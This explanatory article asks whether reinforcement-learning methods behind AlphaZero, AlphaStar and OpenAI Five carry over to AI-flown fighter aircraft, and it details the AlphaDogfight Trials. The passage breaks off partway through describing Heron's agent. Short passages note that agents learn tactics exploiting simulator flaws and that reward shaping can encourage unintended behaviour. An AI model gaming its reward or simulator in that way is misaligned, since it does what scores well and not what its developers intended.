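# Can AI trained on games fight in real air combat? What chess, StarCraft and Dota suggest about autonomous fighter aircraft

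## What is a dogfight, and what could carry over to it from a game?

A dogfight is a close-range battle between fighter aircraft in which each pilot tries to aim a weapon at the other without giving them a shot in return. Fighter pilots have trained for it since the First World War. Serious work on computer programs that could dogfight came much later, after programs had won at a series of games. *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, contrasted AI's record in the two fields. AI had by then beaten chess grandmasters, Go champions and expert players of the video games StarCraft II, in which players build armies and fight in real time, and Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight each other. But no AI could yet outfight a human pilot in a jet. Fifteen months later an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in a simulator,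 and in December 2022 AI agents began flying a real, modified F-16.

Whether we can infer much about air combat from the game victories depends on how such programs learn, what a dogfight requires, and what we expect to carry over.

### Learning by trial and error

The game programs that matter here learned through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, observes a situation and chooses an action. Its surroundings, called the environment, then change, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the aim as finding the policy that collects the most reward over time. In symbols, the aim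 is to maximize the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones.

For example, a program might steer a simulated aircraft that can turn left, turn right or fly straight, and earn one point for every second the nose points at a balloon. At first it turns at random. When a turn happens to bring the nose onto the balloon, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make similar turns more likely in similar positions. After thousands of attempts, the aircraft turns towards the balloon from anywhere, although nobody wrote that rule down.

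If the balloon is very small, a program that turns at random may never score, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Real dogfight agents have the same problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that Lockheed Martin entered in the 2020 contest. The contest simulator gave reward only for holding a narrow aim at short range, so the agent's developers added smaller rewards for getting closer to that position, a technique called reward shaping.

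In self-play, the balloon is replaced by a second aircraft flown by a copy of the same policy. The opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the agent always practises against an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play takes an enormous number of practice fights, far more than anyone could fly with real jets, so the training happens in a simulator, a program that computes what each action would lead to. For chess or StarCraft, the simulator is the game itself, so the agent trains in the same world in which it will later compete. A flight simulator uses equations that approximate the air, the engine and the controls, and a real aircraft's behaviour will differ from them somewhere.

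### How a dogfight works

To hit a manoeuvring aircraft with a gun, an attacker must meet three conditions at once. CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, calls them "In Plane, In Range, and In Lead" in its study *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*. The attacker must turn in the same plane as the target, come close enough, and aim ahead of it, because the target moves while the bullets are in the air. For a First World War machine gun at 100 metres, the necessary lead was about 5 metres, roughly the length of the aircraft. In the jet fights over Korea and Vietnam, it could exceed 100 metres. The defender spoils the shot by turning towards the attacker, which changes the plane, range and lead together.

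Turning uses up energy, and most of the skill lies in deciding when to use it. Naval Air Training Command's *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), the textbook for US Navy student pilots, gives figures for the T-45, a small training jet. The T-45 turns its nose fastest at 410 knots (about 760 km/h), but a pilot who pulls as hard as possible at that speed loses 8 knots every second. The jet can hold its speed in a turn at around 240 to 330 knots. It turns in the smallest circle at 140 to 180 knots, but then has little speed left to give up. Height also stores energy. A pilot can dive to regain speed or use gravity to help turn the nose, but a downward half-loop in the T-45 takes about 6,000 feet (1,800 metres), so the jet's height limits how often a pilot can do this. Navy instructors call deliberately giving up speed for a better angle an "energy excursion", and they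 teach students to do it when it will win them a shot or deny the opponent one.

The attacker tries to reach a cone of sky 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the opponent, which the Navy calls the control zone. An attacker who arrives there with distance, angle and closing speed under control has an advantage that the defender cannot take away. One who arrives too fast flies past the opponent and may become the defender. In Navy training, a gun kill requires holding the sight on the target for a total of one second, or two good "snap shots", which are brief bursts fired as the target crosses the sight.

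The duel looks much like a game, with two players and a clear result, but both players move continuously and at the same time.

### What each side can see

Pilots divide air combat by distance. Within visual range (WVR) they can see each other; beyond visual range (BVR) they fight with radar and missiles. By CSBA's figures, an approaching fighter must come within 1.9 to 2.8 nautical miles (about 3.5 to 5 kilometres) before a pilot with no warning of where to look has a better than even chance of spotting it. At 7 nautical miles the pilot may be physically able to see the fighter, but a single glance has about a 1 in 450 chance of landing on it.

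Missiles reach much further. In the 1991 Gulf War, US pilots who fought beyond visual range detected Iraqi aircraft on their own radar at an average of 42 nautical miles and fired at an average of 10. For the war over Ukraine, Newdick (2026), in *Ukrainian F-16 Scored First Air-To-Air Kill Against A Russian Fighter*, gives a reported range of about 68 miles for one common Russian missile and up to 124 miles for another, but warns that the second is a "sales brochure figure" and probably applies only to large, sluggish targets. In December 2022, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, AI agents from one programme flew the modified F-16 against a simulated enemy beyond visual range, and agents from another flew it in dogfights.

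Distance matters for the comparison with games because it changes what the players know. Chess is a game of perfect information, in which both players see the whole board. In StarCraft and poker, some information is hidden, so players must guess what an opponent is building out of sight or holding. A one-on-one dogfight that starts with both pilots in view of each other is close to chess in this respect. The simulator that Pope and colleagues used gave the agent perfect information about the two aircraft, including the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health", without any sensor noise.

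Real air combat has mostly been won by the side that knew something the other did not. The US Air Force analysed 112 engagements from the Vietnam War and found that 80 percent of the aircrew shot down had not known an attack was coming. Gerd Barkhorn, a German ace with 302 victories, estimated that 80 to 90 percent of his victims suspected nothing, and he regarded manoeuvring combat as high risk for little return. A duel in which both sides always know where the other is leaves out surprise, which decided most of these fights.

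### Why test AI on a fight that hardly happens

Gun duels had almost disappeared from war long before AI agents learned to fly them. CSBA compiled 1,467 claimed victories over fixed-wing combat aircraft from 1965 to 2013. Guns accounted for about half of the victories up to the end of the Yom Kippur War in late 1973, but only 30 of the 498 after that. Missiles accounted for 440 of those later victories. Pilots overclaim, and CSBA thinks the true number of aircraft shot down may be less than half the total, but the shift from guns to missiles is far too large for overclaiming to explain.

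In the database, one combat jet last shot down another with a gun in May 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, when an Iranian F-4E hit an Iraqi Su-22M with its 20 mm cannon. The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* (2020) still listed it as the last recorded gun duel, though "duel" may be too strong a word, since the Su-22 was built mainly to attack ground targets. The last gun victory of any kind in the database came in November 1992, when a Venezuelan F-16 shot down a propeller-driven trainer during a coup attempt.

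Fighter pilots have since used their guns against drones. Kyiv Post's *F-16 Pilot Blasts Russian Shahed From Sky Using Vulcan Cannon* describes a Ukrainian pilot destroying an attack drone, and The Aviationist (2026) points out that such gun kills save expensive missiles but take crews down to very low altitude against comparatively slow targets. This is very different from a turning fight with another jet. In July 2026 the top US general confirmed that a Ukrainian F-16 had shot down a Russian fighter. He did not name the weapon, but given the missiles both sides carry, it would be very surprising if it was a gun.

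Pilots disagree about whether they still need the skill. Air Commodore Jim Beck, a senior British F-35 pilot, thinks the gun's days are "probably over". Felstead (2022), in *Farnborough 2022*, quotes him as saying that the dogfight "happens in the information space now", in the race to learn more about the opponent than the opponent learns about you. Two American former fighter pilots disagreed with him in Business Insider's *Former Navy TOPGUN instructor says the AI that defeated a human pilot*. Guy Snodgrass, the instructor of the title, agreed that dogfighting is irrelevant in the best case, because a pilot wants to deal with the enemy from as far away as possible. But that sometimes fails, and then "you're left to a bullet", said John Venable, who had flown F-16s.

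The Navy textbook takes the same side but overstates it, claiming that history proves most air battles "are fought and won in the visual arena". That fits the wars up to the 1970s, but CSBA's record shows that most victories since the early 1990s came from beyond visual range. The textbook makes a better, narrower argument that jamming, a mistake with the switches, or orders to identify a target by eye can still bring two aircraft together. Something like this happened over Vietnam, where US crews carried long-range missiles but made only two confirmed kills beyond visual range because they distrusted their means of telling friend from foe. A modern close fight need not depend on aiming a gun, since a pilot with a helmet-mounted sight and the latest heat-seeking missiles can fire at any opponent in view, including one behind. CSBA expects such encounters to end often with both aircraft destroyed.

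Although DARPA's 2019 announcement conceded that dogfights "should be rare in the future", the agency chose them as a test for AI because they have a clear objective, a measurable outcome and fixed physical limits set by the aircraft. Much the same qualities make a game convenient for research. New fighter pilots also learn to dogfight before they learn more complicated missions, so experienced pilots know what competence looks like and might trust a machine that showed it. After the 2020 contest Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, said in DARPA (2020) that the goal had been "to earn the respect of a fighter pilot". In Kohler (2024), *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said of the later flights that dogfighting was "the problem to solve" so that testing of AI in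 the air could begin. A win in such a test is therefore evidence that an AI can control an aircraft near its limits against an opponent who fights back, but much weaker evidence that it could win an air war.

### Four things that "transfer" could mean

The trained network itself cannot carry over from a game to air combat. A network is a large collection of numbers, tuned to turn one kind of input into one kind of output. A chess network takes in the arrangement of pieces on 64 squares and puts out a move. The agent that Pope and colleagues built took in the position, speed, acceleration and attitude of its own aircraft, the angles at which the air met the aircraft, and the state of the opponent. It put out settings for four controls (aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle), up to 50 times per simulated second. An engineer could add an airspeed input and a rudder output to the chess network,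 but the numbers in between would still encode facts about bishops and pawns, so a dogfighting policy has to be trained for the purpose.

The training method could carry over, because reinforcement learning can improve a policy for any task that offers observations, actions and a reward. Gorton and colleagues suggest that successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players at Go, helped inspire the recent surge of machine learning in air combat research. We need to check whether air combat also offers the conditions that made the method work so well in games, above all a score that accurately measures success and a fast simulator that matches the real contest.

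Sim-to-real transfer, using a policy trained in simulation to fly a physical aircraft, is a problem that chess programs do not have. Snodgrass predicted in 2020 that the winning algorithm, put into an unmanned aircraft and sent to a real dogfight, "would have crashed and burned pretty quick". In ExecutiveGov's *DARPA's Air Combat Evolution Program Prepares for Phase 2 Subscale Live Flights*, Javorsek called the move from simulation to reality "our biggest focus" at that stage. Later real dogfights do not quite settle Snodgrass's prediction, because he was talking about the 2020 algorithm unchanged, and Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Transfer can be hard even between two pieces of software, and Gorton and colleagues list moving agents from their training environments to military simulators as an open problem.

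Finally, a machine might bring general advantages to any contest: fast reactions, steady aim and attention that does not tire. These do not come from games, and a hand-written program has them as much as a trained one. They could help a lot in a dogfight. CSBA explains that aiming a gun at a manoeuvring target takes a human pilot's whole concentration, leaving none for other enemy aircraft that may be closing in from behind. A computer could aim and keep watch at the same time, provided that its sensors covered the sky. But an aircraft already turning as tightly as its wings allow gains nothing from a quicker decision to turn harder. Venable also complained that the agent in 2020 appeared to have information that it would not get in the real world, so some of its apparent skill may have come from an advantage that exists only in the simulator.

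## How did AI master chess, StarCraft and Dota, and what made those games learnable?

Computers beat people at chess long before any computer learned the game by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion by searching very quickly through possible moves and judging positions with formulas that programmers and strong players had written by hand. An agent trained by reinforcement learning overtook the best hand-built chess program in 2017. In 2019 reinforcement learning produced an agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions and another that reached the top league of StarCraft II. The three agents learned in quite different ways because each game is hard for different reasons, but they all practised in the actual game far more than any person could in a lifetime.

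### Chess: search plus self-play

AlphaZero, built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, started with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe its two main parts in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in December 2018. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A Monte Carlo tree search then tries out sequences of moves from the current position, hundreds of times per turn. The search favours moves that the network rates as probable, that led to good positions on earlier tries, and that it has not yet tried often.

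Suppose the network assigns a 60 percent probability to capturing a knight with the queen. The search tries that move and finds that the opponent can take the queen, after which the network predicts a loss. Later tries therefore go to other moves, and most may end up on a quiet pawn move. AlphaZero will probably play the pawn move, and it also stores the share of tries that each move received. Those shares are usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities, so the network can be trained on them.

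When the game ends, the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller for the stored positions:

(z − v)² − π · log p

Here v is the network's predicted result, p is its list of move probabilities, and π is the list of shares from the search. The first term shrinks as the predictions get closer to the real results, and the second shrinks as the move probabilities get closer to the shares from the search. A small third term keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

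DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess for about nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the training games and 16 newer ones to update the network. An earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 44 million games in a run of the same length, or more than 1,300 per second, with 800 simulations before each move. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion hand-built chess program, after four hours. In the final match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

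The same algorithm also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a new network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), an announcement for general readers, suggested that the method might master "potentially any perfect information game", a class that excludes most of real air combat. The search also relies on exact rules. AlphaZero can calculate exactly which position a move will lead to, so it can look many moves ahead without errors building up in the positions it predicts.

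### StarCraft: imitation, then a league

Besides hiding information, StarCraft has both players act at the same time and gives them far more options than chess does. DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, while a chess player has around 35 legal moves. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes two further difficulties. Random experiments rarely turn up a good new strategy. For example, an agent that already fights well with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft, until it has learned to use them, which takes thousands of correct steps. Strategies can also beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so an agent that practises only against its latest copy may cycle through them forever.

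To deal with the first difficulty, DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to predict what a human player would do next, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. DeepMind then refined it on 16,000 games won by very strong players. This imitator ranked above 84 percent of human players before any reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the agents lost reward for straying too far from the imitator, and in some games they earned extra reward for following an opening that a human had used.

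The human games were essential. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues rated agents on a scale where a higher number means a stronger player. The agent scored 1,540 with all the uses of human data and 149 without any, well below the 418 scored by the game's built-in "very easy" opponent.

League training dealt with the circles. DeepMind trained twelve agents at once and regularly saved frozen copies of them, so that the pool of possible opponents grew to almost 900. The twelve had different jobs:

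- **Main agents** (three, one for each of StarCraft's playable races) had to beat everyone. They played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen players, meeting the ones they tended to lose to more often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the weight given to that opponent was (1 − x) raised to some power, so an opponent it always beat had no weight at all.
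- **Main exploiters** (three) trained only to beat the main agents. It did not matter if anybody else could beat them easily. When an exploiter succeeded in more than 70 percent of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the human imitator, to search for another weakness.
- **League exploiters** (six) looked for strategies that beat the entire league.

Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's score in the smaller experiments from 1,540 to 1,824. Another test showed that an agent trained by self-play alone forgot how to beat opponents it used to beat. It scored almost as well as an agent that also played past opponents, 1,519 against 1,540. But its average win rate against its most difficult past version was only 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the other agent.

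Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's chips, with 16,000 games running at a time. DeepMind then entered AlphaStar anonymously on the public ranking system, where the final version won 61 of its 90 games and ranked above 99.8 percent of players, which is still short of a world title. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an announcement from October of that year, described this as reaching the top league "without any game restrictions". That is fair as a description of the rules, but DeepMind limited how fast the agent could act. The agent also played on only four of the seven current maps, because the publisher had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain it. An earlier version had beaten two professionals 10-0 in December 2018, but under looser limits and on a single map, and one of the professionals was not playing his usual race.

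### Dota: self-play on a very large scale

OpenAI's Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, used neither search nor records of human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of about 159 million adjustable numbers, with a separate copy controlling each of the team's five characters. Each copy received about 16,000 values from the game and chose an action 7.5 times per second. A game lasts about 45 minutes, so each copy made roughly 20,000 decisions before either team won.

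It is hard to tell which of 20,000 decisions deserve credit for a win. OpenAI therefore used reward shaping, giving the agent points for successes such as collecting gold and subtracting the points the other team earned. The discount factor γ determined how far ahead the agent looked, which is roughly T / (1 − γ) seconds if each step lasts T seconds. With steps of 0.133 seconds and γ at 0.9993, that is about three minutes. A skilled agent won more often after OpenAI continued its training with a period of 6 to 12 minutes.

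Five teammates add the problem of who deserves the credit. OpenAI gave each hero the reward

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

and called τ "team spirit". With τ at 0, a hero learns only from the rewards it earns itself, which helps beginners master the basics. With τ at 1, all five share everything equally. OpenAI raised it as training went on.

The agent played its current self in 80 percent of games and older versions in the rest, to stop it from forgetting what it had learned. OpenAI also randomized parts of each game, such as the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that kills weak heroes. Early agents learned never to go near Roshan, and would have kept avoiding it after they had become strong enough to win. The random health sometimes made Roshan easy to kill, so the agents learned that it was worth attacking.

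OpenAI began training OpenAI Five on 30 June 2018. That August, the agent lost two games to professional teams at The International, Dota's biggest tournament. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2-0. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training computation, and estimated that the agent had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. By the day of the match, updating the network had taken about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. That figure excludes the machines that ran the games, and the updates accounted for only about 30 percent of the training cost.

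The following week, OpenAI opened the agent to the public. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, but the opposing team abandoned 3,140 of those. It won 99.0 percent of the rest.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota. It could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the matches excluded items that let a player control several units. Hand-written scripts decided what to buy and which items to keep in reserve. Handling more heroes may have been mostly a matter of more training. In short test runs, training with 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20 percent, but OpenAI never trained such an agent to full strength.

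### What happens when the game changes

During those ten months Valve, the publisher of Dota, released several new versions of the game with new items, new abilities and a changed map. OpenAI also kept changing what the agent could see and do. Adding an input or action can change the size of the network required, making the old network incompatible. Retraining from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so OpenAI developed a way of editing a trained network, which it called surgery.

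The simplest case is adding neurons to a layer. OpenAI gave the new neurons random incoming connections but set their outgoing connections to zero, so at first they had no effect and the agent played exactly as before. Further training could then gradually bring them into use. When the game itself changed, OpenAI could not always match the agent's earlier play exactly and sometimes had to settle for an approximation.

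OpenAI performed surgery on the agent more than twenty times. Its list of major changes includes only three new versions of Dota, so most of the surgery came from its own redesigns. But OpenAI began using the last new version eight days before the match against OG, and the agent could not have been ready without surgery.

Repeated surgery kept OpenAI Five playing at a high level but left it much weaker than an agent trained from scratch. After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent entirely on the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original, and the new agent beat the old one in more than 98 percent of games.

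### What has changed since 2019

By 2026, much smaller teams could build agents that beat the best humans at a real-time strategy game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained one in seven days on four graphics processors. Generals.io is a simple browser game in which players grow armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's base. The agent played only against its current self, without a league or human games to copy, and its rewards depended only on whether it won or lost.

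It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month test on the public ranking system. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. It also won 22 of 23 games against a 2025 agent that had needed imitation, extra rewards and a population of opponents. A lost connection caused the one defeat.

Three changes that needed little extra compute helped. An agent that moves at random almost never captures a distant base, so Straka and colleagues began training with the two bases 2 to 6 squares apart and moved them further apart in stages. They also trained only on the quarter of decisions that had made the most difference to the outcome. Finally, the agent they used for play was a running average of the network over roughly its last thousand updates. They suspect that averaging preserves some skill against opponents that the newest version no longer faces. AlphaStar's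 frozen players served partly the same purpose.

They cite another 2026 result, in the board game Stratego, where a single learner also reached superhuman play despite hidden pieces. Together, the two results make it doubtful that hidden information always requires a league. But Generals.io has one kind of unit and far fewer strategies than StarCraft, and an agent can win most of its games while still having a weakness that a dedicated exploiter would find. Extra rewards did help in a side experiment, where agents trained with them were clearly ahead after one day and still ahead, by less, after two. They might therefore be useful in a dogfighting project with little computing power.

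Like AlphaZero, the agent also trained in a perfect copy of the game. The team's simulator computes more than 40 million turns per second on a single processor. To check its accuracy, the team used it to replay 10,000 human and computer games from the real site, and every square matched on every turn.

### How air combat compares

The table compares the three older games with air combat. The decision time for air combat comes from the agent that Pope and colleagues built for the 2020 contest.

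| | Chess | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | Air combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactness of the simulator** | Exact | Exact | Exact | Approximate |
| **Hidden information** | None | Whatever a player's units cannot see | Whatever the team cannot see | Little in a one-on-one dogfight, a great deal at long range |
| **Time per decision** | About 0.04 seconds in training, much longer in matches | About 0.4 seconds on average | 0.13 seconds | As little as 0.02 seconds |
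| **Number of units** | 16 pieces per side | Up to hundreds per side | 5 heroes per side | 1 aircraft per side in a duel, more in team combat |
| **Stability of the rules** | Fixed | New maps and adjustments | Three new versions in ten months | Fixed physics, but changing aircraft, weapons and tactics |
| **Cost of a loss** | None | None | None | None in a simulator, an aircraft and perhaps a life in reality |
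| **Access to opponents** | Unlimited copies, plus other programs | Unlimited copies, recorded human games, online players | Unlimited copies, professional teams, online players | Unlimited simulated copies, friendly pilots, but hardly ever enemy pilots |

The simulator probably matters most. Berner and colleagues guessed that their method would work for any contest between two opposing teams "which can be simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". Dogfights can be simulated this way, so we should expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that are strong in simulated dogfights. They may not be strong in real ones, because an agent learns whatever wins in its simulator, including tactics that work only because the simulator is wrong. If the simulator understates how much a hard turn slows the aircraft, the agent will learn to turn too hard, and more practice in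 that simulator will strengthen the habit.

Real aircraft cannot supply enough practice to avoid this, and a beginner's mistakes, which were harmless in AlphaZero's games, could destroy them. Engineers also cannot make up the difference by training repeatedly on the same few flights. When OpenAI used each piece of game data two or three times, learning took about twice as long, and using it eight times could stop the agent from becoming competent. Real flights are much more useful for finding and correcting errors in the simulator.

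A single snapshot isn't enough when some information is hidden, so AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both used networks that retained information from earlier in the game. A simulator can help because it has data on what both sides are doing. During AlphaStar's training, the part of the network that predicted the result also received information about the opponent's side, but the part that chose actions did not. In one test, this raised the agent's win rate from 22 to 82 percent. Designers of air combat agents can do the same in simulation, and the finished agent will not need the extra information in flight.

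Short decision times make it difficult to search before acting. AlphaZero's 800 tries took about 0.04 seconds per move in chess training, twice the shortest interval in the table, and each try in a dogfight would also have to predict how two aircraft move. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five used a trained network to choose each action directly, without search. Frequent decisions also put more steps between a good choice and its reward, which is one reason Dota and dogfight training used extra rewards.

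A duel is easier than either video game in that it involves fewer units. The agent flies one aircraft with a handful of controls and has no teammates to share credit with. Adding wingmen would bring back the credit-sharing problem that OpenAI handled with team spirit.

The laws of flight do not change, but an air force may fit a new missile or update the flight software. Its engineers would then have to choose, as OpenAI did, between adapting the old agent and training a new one. They would also have to test the result for safety, which a games company does not need to do.

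The supply of opponents may be the hardest part of these games to reproduce for air combat. An agent can play against copies of itself, but they share its habits, and AlphaStar needed nearly a million human games to learn strategies it would not have found alone. An air force can record its own pilots in practice, but it has far less material on how a rival's pilots would fight. AI developers could also put their game agents online and let thousands of strangers look for weaknesses. An air force can't invite enemy pilots to do that, and it may not discover a weakness until it has lost an aircraft.

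## How were agents taught to dogfight, and what did the 5-0 win show?

DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 to find out whether an AI agent could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated fighters. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the final in August 2020, and its agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, came second with an agent that also beat a human pilot 5-0. Both companies used reinforcement learning, while some other teams relied on hand-written rules.

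### The contest

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the trials for DARPA. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how APL built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and held three main events.

In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents that APL had built. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. More advanced ones followed a script, which might tell them to brake sharply when an enemy closed in from behind, so that the enemy flew past. The best had trained by self-play. The teams received copies of these opponents to practise against.

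The final took place on 18-20 August 2020, after an extra online round in May. The agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third day, the top four met in a knockout, and the winner faced the human pilot.

The agents improved quickly. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that in November they struggled simply to fly the aircraft, but Colonel Javorsek recalled that by January pilots thought their flying "looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers". The teams had also changed aircraft in between, flying simulated F-15s in the first event and F-16s from the second onwards, according to Trevithick (2020) in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*.

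The pandemic delayed the final by four months, which may have affected who won. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said that Heron was well ahead in April, but its rivals caught up while its agent stopped improving. He did not know whether Heron would have won in June or July. Heron pulled ahead again just before the final.

The flight model came from JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates the forces on an aircraft and its resulting motion. An agent could change its controls 50 times per simulated second and knew the exact state of both aircraft. Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed agent, call the simulator "high-fidelity". That is fair compared with most earlier research, which used cruder flight models or let agents choose only from preset manoeuvres. But the simulator was an unclassified approximation of the F-16, and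 nobody had to show that a policy trained in it could fly the real aircraft.

### How an agent scored

An agent damaged its opponent by keeping it inside the weapons engagement zone, the region in front of an aircraft in which its weapon can hit. In the trials this was a cone 2 degrees wide that extended from the aircraft's nose and counted between 500 and 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). Some press reports call it a one-degree cone because they measure from the centre line to the edge. If d is the distance between the aircraft in feet, the damage per second was

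D = (3000 − d) / 2500

At 1,000 feet, for example, the damage is (3000 − 1000) / 2500 = 0.8 per second. If an aircraft starts with a health of 1, as the scale of the formula suggests, it would survive for 1.25 seconds. At 2,500 feet the damage falls to 0.2 per second, so the attacker would have to hold its aim for 5 seconds. Damage peaked at 1 per second at 500 feet and was zero at any closer range.

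This was difficult because the cone was narrow. At 1,000 feet away, it was about 35 feet across, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. The attacker therefore had to point its nose within about 17 feet of the opponent's centre while both aircraft were moving at hundreds of miles per hour.

An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it went below 1,000 feet, a limit pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

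The contest involved no bullets, so an agent only had to point straight at its opponent, as if it carried a laser. A pilot with a real gun must aim ahead of the target. The agent also did not have to decide when to fire. Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that the data for learning when to fire would have been "really sparse".

### Lockheed's agent: three policies and a selector

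Pope and colleagues trained three separate policies to fly the aircraft and a fourth to choose between them.

The first policy learned to reach the control zone behind an opponent. The reward for its position used two angles. One, θ, measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The other, φ, measures how far the agent is from being directly behind the opponent. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 180 degrees. The reward was

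(θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

S(φ) acts as a smooth switch that is almost 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and almost 1 when it is in front. Behind the opponent, the formula comes to about 1 − θ, so the agent gets the highest reward by pointing straight at its target. In front of the opponent, the formula comes to about −1 wherever the agent points, so it can only increase its reward by leaving that position. Other terms rewarded the agent for closing in from behind and getting a shot, and penalized it for overshooting, giving the opponent a shot and flying too low. Some of these terms counted for more than position, since the agent could gain up to 3 for a shot and lose up to 4 for flying too low, while the position formula stays between −1 and 1.

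The other two policies were shooters. They received no reward for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. Their penalty for pointing away from the opponent was θ raised to the power 4/9, which makes even small aiming errors matter. An agent loses 0.36 for pointing 18 degrees off target and 0.10 for pointing 1 degree off. With a penalty of θ, those figures would be 0.10 and 0.006, and the agent would gain much less from correcting small errors.

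The two shooters differed mainly in how they weighted shots by distance. For the aggressive one, the weight on a shot rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, so it went for close shots that did a lot of damage but exposed it to a counterattack. The conservative one used a weight of 3 at every distance. It tried to keep its opponent in the cone even if it scored little, and it avoided the opponent's long shots as carefully as close ones.

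The selector chose one of the three policies ten times per second, and the chosen policy set the controls five times before the next choice. Lockheed trained the three flying policies for up to a month, froze them, and trained the selector for up to a week. The selector's reward resembled the contest's score. It depended mostly on the shots each side got, with smaller penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low.

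Those penalties seem to have helped. Lockheed tested each version of the agent in 300 fights, 100 against each of three opponents, and subtracted losses from wins. The first version scored 52, and the one it entered in the final scored 134. A version whose selector was rewarded only for shots scored 91, although its training differed in other ways too. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behaviour and stop an agent from finding better solutions. They preferred to start their own agents on easy versions of the fight and increase the difficulty in stages.

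Lockheed's agent trained against thirty opponents as well as itself. It began with easy scripted opponents and moved on to earlier versions of itself, its own flying policies, and imitations of rival teams' agents. Like AlphaStar, it spent more time on the opponents that gave it trouble. Each opponent made up between 0.2 and 11.7 percent of its fights, so the agent kept practicing against the ones it had already learned to beat.

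Lockheed's team also found that moving a trained network to a different type of graphics processor changed its outputs by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. At 50 decisions per second, these changes could build up enough to turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win, so the agent was not necessarily worse on the second processor. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training. But a simulator's errors are far larger than one part in a million, so a real fight is unlikely to follow the same course as a simulated one.

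### Heron's agent: one policy and a league

Heron's agent, Falco, learned everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics as a single task, which engineers call end-to-end learning. In *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*, Host reports that Darcey credited the victory to this approach and contrasted it with rivals' hand-written expert systems and layered hybrids. This contrast overstates the difference from Lockheed, which used reinforcement learning in both layers of its agent. Unlike Heron's engineers, though, Lockheed's chose their agent's three fighting styles in advance.

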